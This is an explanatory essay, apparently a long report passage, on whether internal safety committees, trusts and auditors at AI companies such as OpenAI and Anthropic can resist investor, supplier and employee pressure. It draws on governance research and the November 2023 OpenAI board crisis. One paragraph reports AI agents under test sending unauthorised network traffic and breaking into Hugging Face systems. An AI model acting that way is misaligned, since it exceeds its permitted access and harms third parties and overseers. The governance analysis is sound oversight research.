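# Can Safety Inspectors Inside an AI Company Hold Out Against Investor Pressure?

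## Who inspects for safety inside an AI company, and what an override is

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run their own safety checks before releasing a new one. Most have published a safety framework, a written policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A few have also given a committee, an officer or a trust some say over whether a model is released. Suppose such a committee asks to delay a new model by six weeks because its safeguards against cyberattacks failed in a third of the trials. A rival will launch a comparable model in two weeks. Management wants to release the model now, as do the investors, who are about to put in more money because of it, and most of the staff own shares. Nobody outside the company can enforce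 the committee's request or has to be told about it. Can the committee's objection hold, and if so, why?

Internal inspection authority is the right of a person or body inside a company to examine its systems and records and to object to a decision on safety grounds. Hold power is the right to delay or block a release or a training run until the company meets a safety concern. Many bodies have inspection authority without hold power. For example, a staff group may read every test report and write a recommendation that the chief executive is free to ignore. External enforcement is the power of a body that the company neither pays nor appoints to compel disclosure, stop an activity or punish. Courts, regulators and state attorneys general have this power within their remits, but a testing firm under contract to the company does not, however good its tests are. Investor pressure includes direct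 demands from shareholders as well as pressure from the company's need for capital, its valuation, its commercial partners and its employees' own shares, which often acts without anyone making a demand.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever holds the information, so the right to decide can be worth little.

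In their model a principal has the right to choose among projects, and an agent works under her. At the start neither knows which projects are good, and some are so bad that choosing blind is worse than choosing nothing. Both can spend effort on finding out. With probability E the principal learns what she needs and picks the project she likes best, which brings her a gain of B. Otherwise she depends on the agent. With probability e he has done his homework and proposes his own favourite, which has a chance α of bringing her the same gain B and otherwise brings her nothing. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

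E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The second term covers the cases in which the agent effectively decides. The principal could refuse his proposal, but she approves it because she has no better alternative.

Suppose a safety committee is the principal and management is the agent. The committee's four part-time directors meet management for two hours before each major release. The company's testers have run forty evaluations, but management's slides cover only eight of them and list the one failure as fixed. The committee has full power to hold the release but sees no reason to. If its members go through the raw results themselves for one release in five, E is 0.2. For the other four, management has real authority over a decision that belongs to the committee on paper, even if nobody lies.

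Aghion and Tirole's model fits a safety committee badly in one respect. In their model, a principal who approves a proposal that does not suit her at worst misses a gain, whereas a committee that approves a dangerous AI system may allow a disaster. A committee that lacks information therefore has good reason to withhold approval. Whether withholding approval stops a release depends on the default. If a release needs the committee's approval, management has to supply the information that will win it, but if the release goes ahead unless the committee objects, the committee's ignorance helps management.

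### Five forms of override

An override is any act by which management, the board or owners go against a safety judgment or ensure that nobody makes one. It can take at least five forms. The examples are invented and continue the case of the six-week delay.

- Overruling the objection: the chief executive reads the committee's request and ships on Friday anyway.
- Bypassing the review: management classes the new model as an update to the old one, and updates do not go to the committee.
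- Rewriting the rule: a week before launch, the board raises the failure rate that triggers a delay from 10% to 40%.
- Starving the reviewers: the committee receives a 300-page test report on Thursday evening and has to vote on Friday morning.
- Removing the people: the officer who keeps asking for delays learns that her job has moved into the product team, under someone else.

Formal hold power protects a committee against a chief executive who would overrule it, but gives little protection against the other overrides on the list. Most of those are hard to tell from ordinary management, because rules do need revision and teams do get reorganised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* when they compared successive versions of the companies' policies. The draft framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set specific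 capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released a model, Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final version without the thresholds. xAI gave no reasons, so an outsider cannot tell whether this was an override or a reconsideration of badly drawn thresholds.

### OpenAI: a board committee and a staff group

OpenAI set up its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member. By September OpenAI had turned it into an oversight committee without him. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole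 Seligman, formerly general counsel of Sony. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee "along with the full board" can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

Those quoted words don't make clear whether four members can hold a release that the rest of the board wants. O'Brien (2025) wrote in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that the committee has the authority to halt a release. Kolter described a weaker power to him, saying the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Kolter would not say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

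The committee gets most of its information from briefings by the leaders it oversees. OpenAI also promised it regular contact with staff on the safety and security teams, and the company's framework lets it require reports from leadership. How much this helps depends on how often the members use these powers and whether they have their own staff to review what they receive. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien he was cautiously optimistic, provided the committee could hire staff.

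The committee's place in the corporate structure is a further complication. In October 2025 OpenAI put its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Kolter has no seat on the for-profit board, but under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general he may attend all its meetings and see what it learns about safety decisions. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026 on similar terms, as a non-voting observer on the commercial side. On paper, the committee sits above the for-profit board, which has the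 most reason to want a launch, but the committee's chair cannot vote on that board's decisions.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of senior staff from across the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group receives one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards, then makes recommendations. Leadership can approve or reject them, and the SSC oversees the outcome. Stelling and colleagues also quote provisions that let leadership decide without the group's participation and let the board reverse a decision. The group can therefore inspect but cannot impose a hold. An executive who overruled or bypassed it would be acting within the rules, and only the board could reverse the decision.

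These rules may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review that a model must pass at each step from research to internal use to public release, a default that favours reviewers. But the company also writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the SSC. Taken literally, "may" lets someone else choose which determinations reach either body. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which did the underlying work of assessing catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, as Constantin (2026) set out in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

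### Anthropic: a trust and an officer

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave its independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), power over board appointments but not over releases. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. They also receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company.

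Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They came from organisations such as the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and one of them was Paul Christiano, who later joined OpenAI's committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Neil Buddy Shah, one of the original five, was still chair in October 2026. A later addition was the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background in law, governance and international affairs Shah praised.

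The trust's right to information is fairly broad. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. These exceptions probably limit the trustees' authority less than having to request information does, because trustees have to know that a test took place before they can ask for its results.

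To stop a release, the trustees would have to work through the board. They can replace the directors they elect, and those directors can press or replace the chief executive. The trust cannot dismiss him itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which cites the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. This process is slow when a launch is two weeks away. The trustees' power could still have an effect long before a launch, if the chief executive knows who elects the board and so avoids a conflict with the trustees.

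Even the trust's board majority may be less secure than it looks. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics and so a source to treat with care, reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

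The person nearest to a release decision is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the May 2025 version of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the officer, who then shared their decisions with the board and the trust. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and the policy promised a way to take complaints about the officer's conduct to the board. If a release needed signatures from both the chief executive and the officer, the officer could hold it by declining to sign. OpenAI's advisory group has no power this strong. However, Stelling and colleagues could not work out whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who made them, and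 an officer who did both would in effect be checking their own work. Anthropic replaced this version of the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's board also has a new safety and risk committee. In October 2026, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* listed its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

### Twelve companies scored

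Other large developers have disclosed much less. Google DeepMind's framework refers to unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies." Meta mentions a leadership team that makes the decisions, but no standing body that could challenge it. Microsoft is somewhat clearer. It makes specified categories of senior executives responsible for risk, has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, and places its framework under the company's independent internal audit. xAI promises to protect whistleblowers and to review its own compliance regularly. None of the four frameworks gives a clear right to stop a release to a body separate from the managers who decide on it.

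These descriptions come from Stelling and colleagues, whose study is the most detailed comparison of what the companies have put in writing. Most of its authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. The researchers scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A score of 0% means the company does not mention the matter, 50% that it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% that nothing is missing. Commitments worded as "we may" score lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

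Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best governance provisions among the twelve would have scored 75%, the widest such gap in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this gap may be a problem of adoption. Board risk committees and internal auditors have long existed in banking and nuclear power, so AI companies would not have to invent them.

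| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Independent challenge to management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
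| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% | 15% | 25% | 16% |

Two smaller companies matched OpenAI in one category each. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90% for a board committee, and G42, an Emirati AI company, also scored 50% for independent challenge. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. On internal audit, seven of the twelve companies scored zero, and Microsoft scored highest at 50%.

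Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they acknowledge the limits of doing so. A company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing a model card, the summary of test results that its framework had promised. A process also earns credit for existing, whether or not it works. OpenAI's 90% for the SSC therefore reflects formal authority, meaning that a committee exists and the board can reverse a decision. It doesn't measure how much the committee knows when management briefs it. The scores also predate Anthropic's new policy and whatever OpenAI's rewriting produces.

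### What the law asks of these companies

The law regulates AI companies mainly by holding them to safety rules they write themselves. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a breach remains unclear. OpenAI has published a governance document that matches its practices to both laws. Neither law makes a company wait for a regulator's permission before it releases a model. Attorneys general can act more directly, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November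 2026. The four firms in that title are outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) that will get deep access to OpenAI's models and internal systems, in some cases working inside the company. They may learn more than any regulator now does, but they are there by agreement with OpenAI and cannot order it to stop anything.

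## The case that a well-designed internal authority can hold

The case for internal inspection is that people inside a company can find and stop dangers that outsiders would miss, and that the company can protect those people well enough for their objections to survive commercial pressure. This case does not depend on today's committees being strong. Much of it goes back to Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. In 2022 and 2023, he took the methods that banks and other large firms use to supervise their managers and applied them to AI companies.

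### What insiders can see and do

Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a model can acquire dangerous abilities unexpectedly during training and that a thief could steal it before launch. Outsiders usually arrive later and see less than staff do. OpenAI once let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of two of its models, but only for a limited time and at a limited rate, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". They published the letter after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff in 2026.

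Insiders can also fail to recognise a warning sign. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents that the company was testing, but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). By then agents had also broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The two-month lag weakens the claim that insiders see dangers first, but it fits Schuett's proposal, since a team whose only job is checking might have followed up the traffic in May.

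Insiders can also act quickly. A research lead can stop a training run within hours, while a regulator would first have to learn that the run existed. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. Auditors are slower. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid, unscheduled audit takes six to eight weeks, and they cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days, so one such audit would take 38% to 51% of that interval. Only people who already work on the model, or an officer who must sign off on the release, can delay the release for a few days while someone checks the model.

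Companies also have an advantage in expertise, because they employ many of the people who know how to test these models. But auditing an organisation takes different skills. Schuett found few candidates with both sets of skills and suggested that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

### Why investors might accept a delay

A delay can protect investors' money. Schuett's example is Google's chatbot Bard, which made mistakes in a public demonstration in 2023, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 9%, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

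The strength of this argument depends on who bears the harm. Suppose a six-week delay costs a company's investors $300 million in lost sales, and better safeguards against cyberattacks lower the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. If the accident would cost the investors $50 billion, the delay saves them $500 million on average in accident losses, so they should want it. But if four-fifths of that $50 billion falls on hospitals and banks whose systems go down, the delay saves the investors only $100 million on average, and they do better by launching. Bard's mistakes immediately hurt Alphabet's shareholders and hardly anyone else, whereas the accidents that safety frameworks are meant to prevent would mostly hurt people other than shareholders.

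When safety and profit conflict, the law lets directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, accept a lower profit for the sake of its public purpose. They may also decide that staying ahead of a less careful rival serves that purpose better, and launch anyway. Much therefore depends on who the directors are and what they believe. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He added that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

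### The three lines of defence

Good directors still need to know what is happening in the company. For this Schuett turns to the three lines of defence, a scheme for dividing up responsibility for risk that spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. Schuett (2022) fits it to an AI company in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*:

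- Operating teams build the models and manage the risks that come with them. Each research lead answers for their own project, and an executive in charge of research or products answers for all of them.
- Risk and compliance staff advise the operating teams, monitor them and challenge them. A chief risk officer leads this work.
- Internal auditors check whether everyone else's risk management works. They stand outside management and report to the board.

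In the six-week delay case, the team that built the safeguards reports how often they fail. The risk staff ask whether the tests were hard enough, and the auditors check whether the committee's slides match all forty evaluations. The chief risk officer then tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer's account.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, E rises from 0.2 to 0.8 if committee members read the raw results themselves for one release in five and auditors read them on the committee's behalf for another three. Management then has real authority over one release in five instead of four in five. The gain lasts only while the auditors work for the board, and Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. The risk staff may not realise that they see only what the operating teams choose to show them.

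Nobody has shown that the scheme as a whole reduces risk, and Schuett found no good studies when he looked. The evidence he found concerns only internal audit. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But an audit may reassure managers without reducing the actual risk.

### An audit design for AI companies

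Schuett argued for an audit team but left open how it would work from day to day. Gomez and colleagues propose a design in which auditors examine the model, the systems around it and the way the company makes decisions. For the delayed release, a model audit would check whether the cyberattack tests accurately measure what the model can do. A systems audit would check whether the company would notice a customer using the model to attack a hospital. A governance audit would check whether the committee received the full results before it voted.

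Findings about a model go out of date fastest, cost the most and are the most likely to delay a release. Findings about governance last longest and cost the least, but they can mislead if auditors check nothing else. In 2017, attackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax through known security holes it had left open, even though it had risk registers and incident policies on paper.

The head of audit proposes a programme of reviews, usually for the next twelve months, and the board approves it and receives the findings. The auditors can be employees, an outside firm or both. Employees know the company and can handle its secrets within its own security, but outsiders may doubt that the company can review itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, needs access to its secrets and may want to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues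 lean towards an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. They also want a cooling-off period so that engineers who move into audit don't review safeguards they recently helped to build.

Professional standards call for unrestricted access, which is harder to grant at a company whose models would be dangerous if stolen. Gomez and colleagues sort the information by what it lets an auditor establish. Policies and procedures show whether a suitable safeguard exists on paper. Interviews and incident records show whether staff follow it. Logs, test data and the model itself show whether it works, but they are also the most dangerous to share. Secure rooms and time-limited sessions can reduce the danger. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance, so that the board at least learns what they could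 not verify.

Audit frequency involves a similar trade-off. With annual audits, three new models could appear between audits, while quarterly audits would repeatedly take the same engineers away from safety work. Gomez and colleagues would keep annual audits for governance, add more frequent ones where models change fastest, and monitor some technical controls automatically.

The case rests on practice in other industries, with no results yet from an AI company that has a team of internal safety inspectors. The EU's code of practice may soon produce some. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for checking their risk processes and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, although the code does not say who must do the checking.

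### Five conditions and the overrides they block

An audit team or committee with all this information can still lose to a determined chief executive. Schuett, Gomez and Rosenbacke and their colleagues together describe five protections against that. Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone outside the company to have the final power to stop it, but they think a company can adopt some of these protections immediately and on its own.

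| Condition | Overrides it hinders | Overrides it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The board appoints and dismisses the inspectors | Removing the people, if management wants them gone | Removal by the board, and the four other forms |
| A protected budget | Starving the reviewers of staff and money | Starving them of time, and the four other forms |
| A right to information | Starving the reviewers of facts; bypassing the review, if they can see every planned release | Overruling, rewriting the rule, removing the people |
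| Written reasons for any override | Overruling; rewriting the rule, if the duty covers changes of rules | Bypassing, starving, removing the people |
| A route past the chief executive | Any form, if management acts without the board | Any form, if the board agrees |

**Appointment and dismissal.** A head of audit who answers to the board does not have to fear the chief executive's reaction to a critical report. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) proposes stronger protection for ethics board members, who could be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never because of a decision on substance.

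Such rules protect the inspectors but not the staff who bring them information. Korbak and colleagues wrote to OpenAI's SSC that their own abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account is disputed. If they are right, a committee could keep all its formal protections and still receive less and less information from staff. Reorganising a team could have the same effect without any dismissals. Constantin reported such a reorganisation of OpenAI's preparedness staff, though the company disputes this.

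Schuett and colleagues recommend funding the committee several years in advance, so that a company cannot punish a decision by cutting the next year's budget. They base this on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram and receives about $20 million a year from a trust that Meta funds ahead of time. A committee also needs enough time to review the material, which it would not have if it received 300 pages on Thursday evening and voted on Friday morning.

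An auditor with standing access to the test database does not need to know in advance which results to ask for, whereas Anthropic's trustees do. The right of access also needs a set review period that begins only when the last document arrives, so that management gains nothing by sending it late.

**Written reasons.** Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to record each important decision before acting on it, including who made it, any challenge and the response. An executive could still override a warning and launch, but their name would appear in a public summary. The challenger's name would stay confidential. If the duty covered changes to the safety framework, it would also have applied to xAI's unexplained removal of its thresholds.

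Bypassing is harder to catch this way, because a review that never happens produces no objection to answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore also record earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that concerns go to a named senior manager and then to the board, with a time limit at each step. Schuett adds that auditors could receive complaints from whistleblowers and take them to the board. A chief executive who wanted to ship a product quickly would then have to deal with a board that already knew about the objection.

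The conditions protect least against rewriting the rule, because explaining a change is easier than resisting one. OpenAI partly addressed this in its 2024 statement by giving the SSC the task of approving the framework that sets launch criteria, so management should not be able to raise the acceptable failure rate on its own.

### Powers the board can take back

A board that grants all five protections can also repeal them. Schuett and colleagues accept that directors or senior managers can disband any ethics board inside a company, and that such a board has no legal means of enforcing its decisions. Outside advisory bodies have not done much better. Google closed an advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, amid protests over some of its members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board,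 and nine of the eleven members resigned.

Proponents suggest placing the safety body outside the company, in a separate legal entity whose decisions the company promises by contract to follow. Meta's Oversight Board works roughly this way. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a company, and that company engages the members, whose rulings on posts bind Meta. Meta's directors cannot simply abolish the Oversight Board by a vote, although Meta does appoint the trustees.

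A contract also has limits. Schuett and colleagues note that the worst legal consequence of defying the body is liability for breach of contract, and they expect few companies to accept such a constraint. A company that would lose $300 million from a six-week delay has good reason to pay a $50 million penalty and launch. Meta's example is also an easy case, because restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing.

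Even without a contract, taking powers back from an internal safety authority can hurt a company. The authority's members can resign publicly, and employees who are hard to replace can threaten to leave. But this pressure depends on people finding out, and Kolter will not say whether OpenAI's committee has ever asked for a delay. Publishing the reasons for decisions would help, though less at a company whose founders control enough votes to replace any directors who resist.

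Schuett calls internal audit an obvious first step that might not be sufficient, and he warns against relying on companies to adopt it voluntarily. He expects that AI developers will eventually need regulation, which may include a legal duty to have auditors.

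## The case that investors defeat internal authority, and how far they have pressed

Some legal scholars expect AI companies to take back the powers they give their safety inspectors, or to let those powers go unused, because investors, suppliers and employees earn more when a company grows faster and can damage it when it slows down. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the *Harvard Law Review* published in 2025, presents this case in full. Its main evidence is the five days in November 2023 in which OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back.

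### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments over time, even when most shareholders want to keep them.

Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid doing harm. A bidder offers shareholders more than the market price and plans to drop the restraint. Each shareholder weighs her gain against the harm, but she discounts the harm by the chance that her own decision would cause it. Say she would gain $1,000 by selling and would pay $50,000 to prevent the harm. If there is one chance in 100,000 that her sale decides the outcome, the harm counts for only 50 cents in her decision, so she sells, and so do the others. Directors who see this coming adopt the bidder's policy to keep their jobs. Many directors also believe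 that the law obliges them to maximise returns, so they can drop the restraint even without a bidder.

Hart and Zingales suggested moving power away from shareholders, for example through a charter clause, shares with unequal votes, or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this, with a nonprofit board and a trust respectively. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He thought that good corporate governance could help for a transitional period, but that governments should quickly accept a role in AI safety.

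The Harvard chapter adds that both companies guarded against the wrong people. As private companies, they had no scattered shareholders and faced no hostile bids, but they did have employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Unlike a shareholder who sells her shares, a dissatisfied engineer or cloud provider can stop the company from working. Citing Gad Weiss's manuscript *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2024), the chapter says that these structures contain no check on such people.

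The chapter also points to a gap in enforcing the duties of Anthropic's trustees. Stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can sue the trustees. They might well sue them for hurting the company, but would be unlikely to sue them for allowing a profitable but unsafe launch.

### Five sources of pressure

AI companies raise capital in stages, and each knows it will need money again within a year or so. This gives prospective investors leverage, because they can ask for conditions, offer a lower price or stay away. Investors who have already paid have little hold on the company beyond their votes.

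Suppose the company whose safety committee wants to delay a model by six weeks, at a cost of $300 million in lost sales, is about to raise $10 billion. If investors value it at $200 billion before the new money, the existing owners give up 10/210 of the company, or 4.8%. If the delay worries investors and they value it at only $150 billion, the owners give up 10/160, or 6.25%. If the company is really worth $200 billion, the lower valuation costs its owners about $3.1 billion, about ten times the lost sales. The same delay six months after the round closed would cost them only the lost sales.

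Suppliers of computing power have a more immediate hold. A substantial part of Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI reportedly consisted of cloud computing credits, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Suppliers also bind companies through long contracts. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists roughly $500 billion of commitments for chips and data centres that it cannot cancel. The total depends on what is included, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts it at nearly $900 billion. Holding a model back delays some of the revenue needed to pay these bills.

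Employees usually make a company more cautious, because they lose their jobs if it fails and gain little if it does very well. Owning shares changes these incentives. Suppose a careful strategy keeps a company worth $100 billion, while a fast one makes it worth $250 billion or bankrupts it, with equal probability. An engineer on a fixed salary prefers the careful strategy. If she also owns 0.01% of the company, the careful strategy is worth $10 million to her and the fast one $12.5 million on average. She may still prefer the certain $10 million, but the risk of losing her job gives her little reason for caution, because a rival would hire her within days.

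Some staff will press the other way, as did the OpenAI researchers whose concerns delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, though they presumably owned shares too. The chapter treats employees as a bloc that wants profit, which fits November 2023 better than the Astra delay.

A founder whom the company cannot replace weakens the board's strongest power, which is to dismiss the chief executive. The board has the same legal power to dismiss him however many employees would leave with him. If one in twenty would leave, the board can accept the loss and appoint someone else, but if nineteen in twenty would leave, dismissing him destroys the organisation that the board is supposed to govern.

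A company that delays a model while its rivals don't may lose customers for good. If two companies both delay for six weeks, neither loses much, because their customers have nowhere better to go. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that many of its customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time. Investors also punish companies that fall behind. The Harvard chapter cites Samsung, which lost more than $120 billion in market value in 2024 as investors worried that it was losing the AI race.

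These pressures can weaken a safety committee without anyone overruling it. Directors who expect to need money, computing power and staff next year can appoint agreeable reviewers, or write a framework full of "we may" clauses, long before any reviewer objects. If the amoral drift argument is right, open overrides should be rare and inspectors should gradually ask for less. That is hard to test, because a committee that never asks for a delay may be weak or may have had no reason to ask.

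### Paying staff and lenders to care about safety

If shares cause the problem, a company could change how it pays employees. The Harvard chapter considers performance share units, where the number of shares an employee receives, typically after three years, depends on results. An AI company could give more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents.

But someone would have to measure safety, and would then have great influence over everyone's pay. The chapter favors an outside referee modelled on Anthropic's trust, since a board that had itself drifted would be tempted to set easy targets. It cites a study of executive pay by Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett, which found that executives nearly always reach the environmental and social targets their companies set. Timing is also a problem. If a dangerous system is decades away, shares that an engineer receives in three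 years will not make her careful about her small part of it, and few people would accept a job that paid them in twenty years.

Lenders could also hold a company to its mission. Legal scholars have proposed a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and another that pays low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Under either bond, abandoning the mission would cost the existing owners money. The company could also use the borrowed cash to pay staff instead of giving them shares. But few investors want to lend on such terms, and OpenAI justified its move towards an ordinary for-profit structure by saying that donations and capped returns were inadequate.

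### Five days in November 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole company in 2023. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. Generally, only the directors or a state attorney general could sue over a breach of those duties. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no board seat. The six directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

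On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. The only public reason they gave was that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day.

Over the weekend investors and employees pressed the directors to reverse the decision, and Microsoft was central to the negotiations. The talks stalled over who would sit on the board. Late on Sunday the directors instead appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

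By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the board resigned. Microsoft had assured them all jobs, so they risked little by making the threat. They seemed likely to lose money if they stayed, because outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering whether to value their own stakes at zero.

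Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his seat in March 2024. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024 because of antitrust concerns. In February 2024 the investment firm Thrive Capital finished buying employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

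No investor or employee had the legal power to remove the directors. The directors gave way because refusing would have left them in control of a nonprofit with few staff, whose main supplier employed its former chief executive. They faced pressure from capital, computing power, employees' shares and an irreplaceable founder all at once, and each pressure strengthened the others. Microsoft's job offers made the employees' threat to leave believable, and that threat gave investors reason to expect their shares to become worthless.

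### What the review, the testimony and the books added

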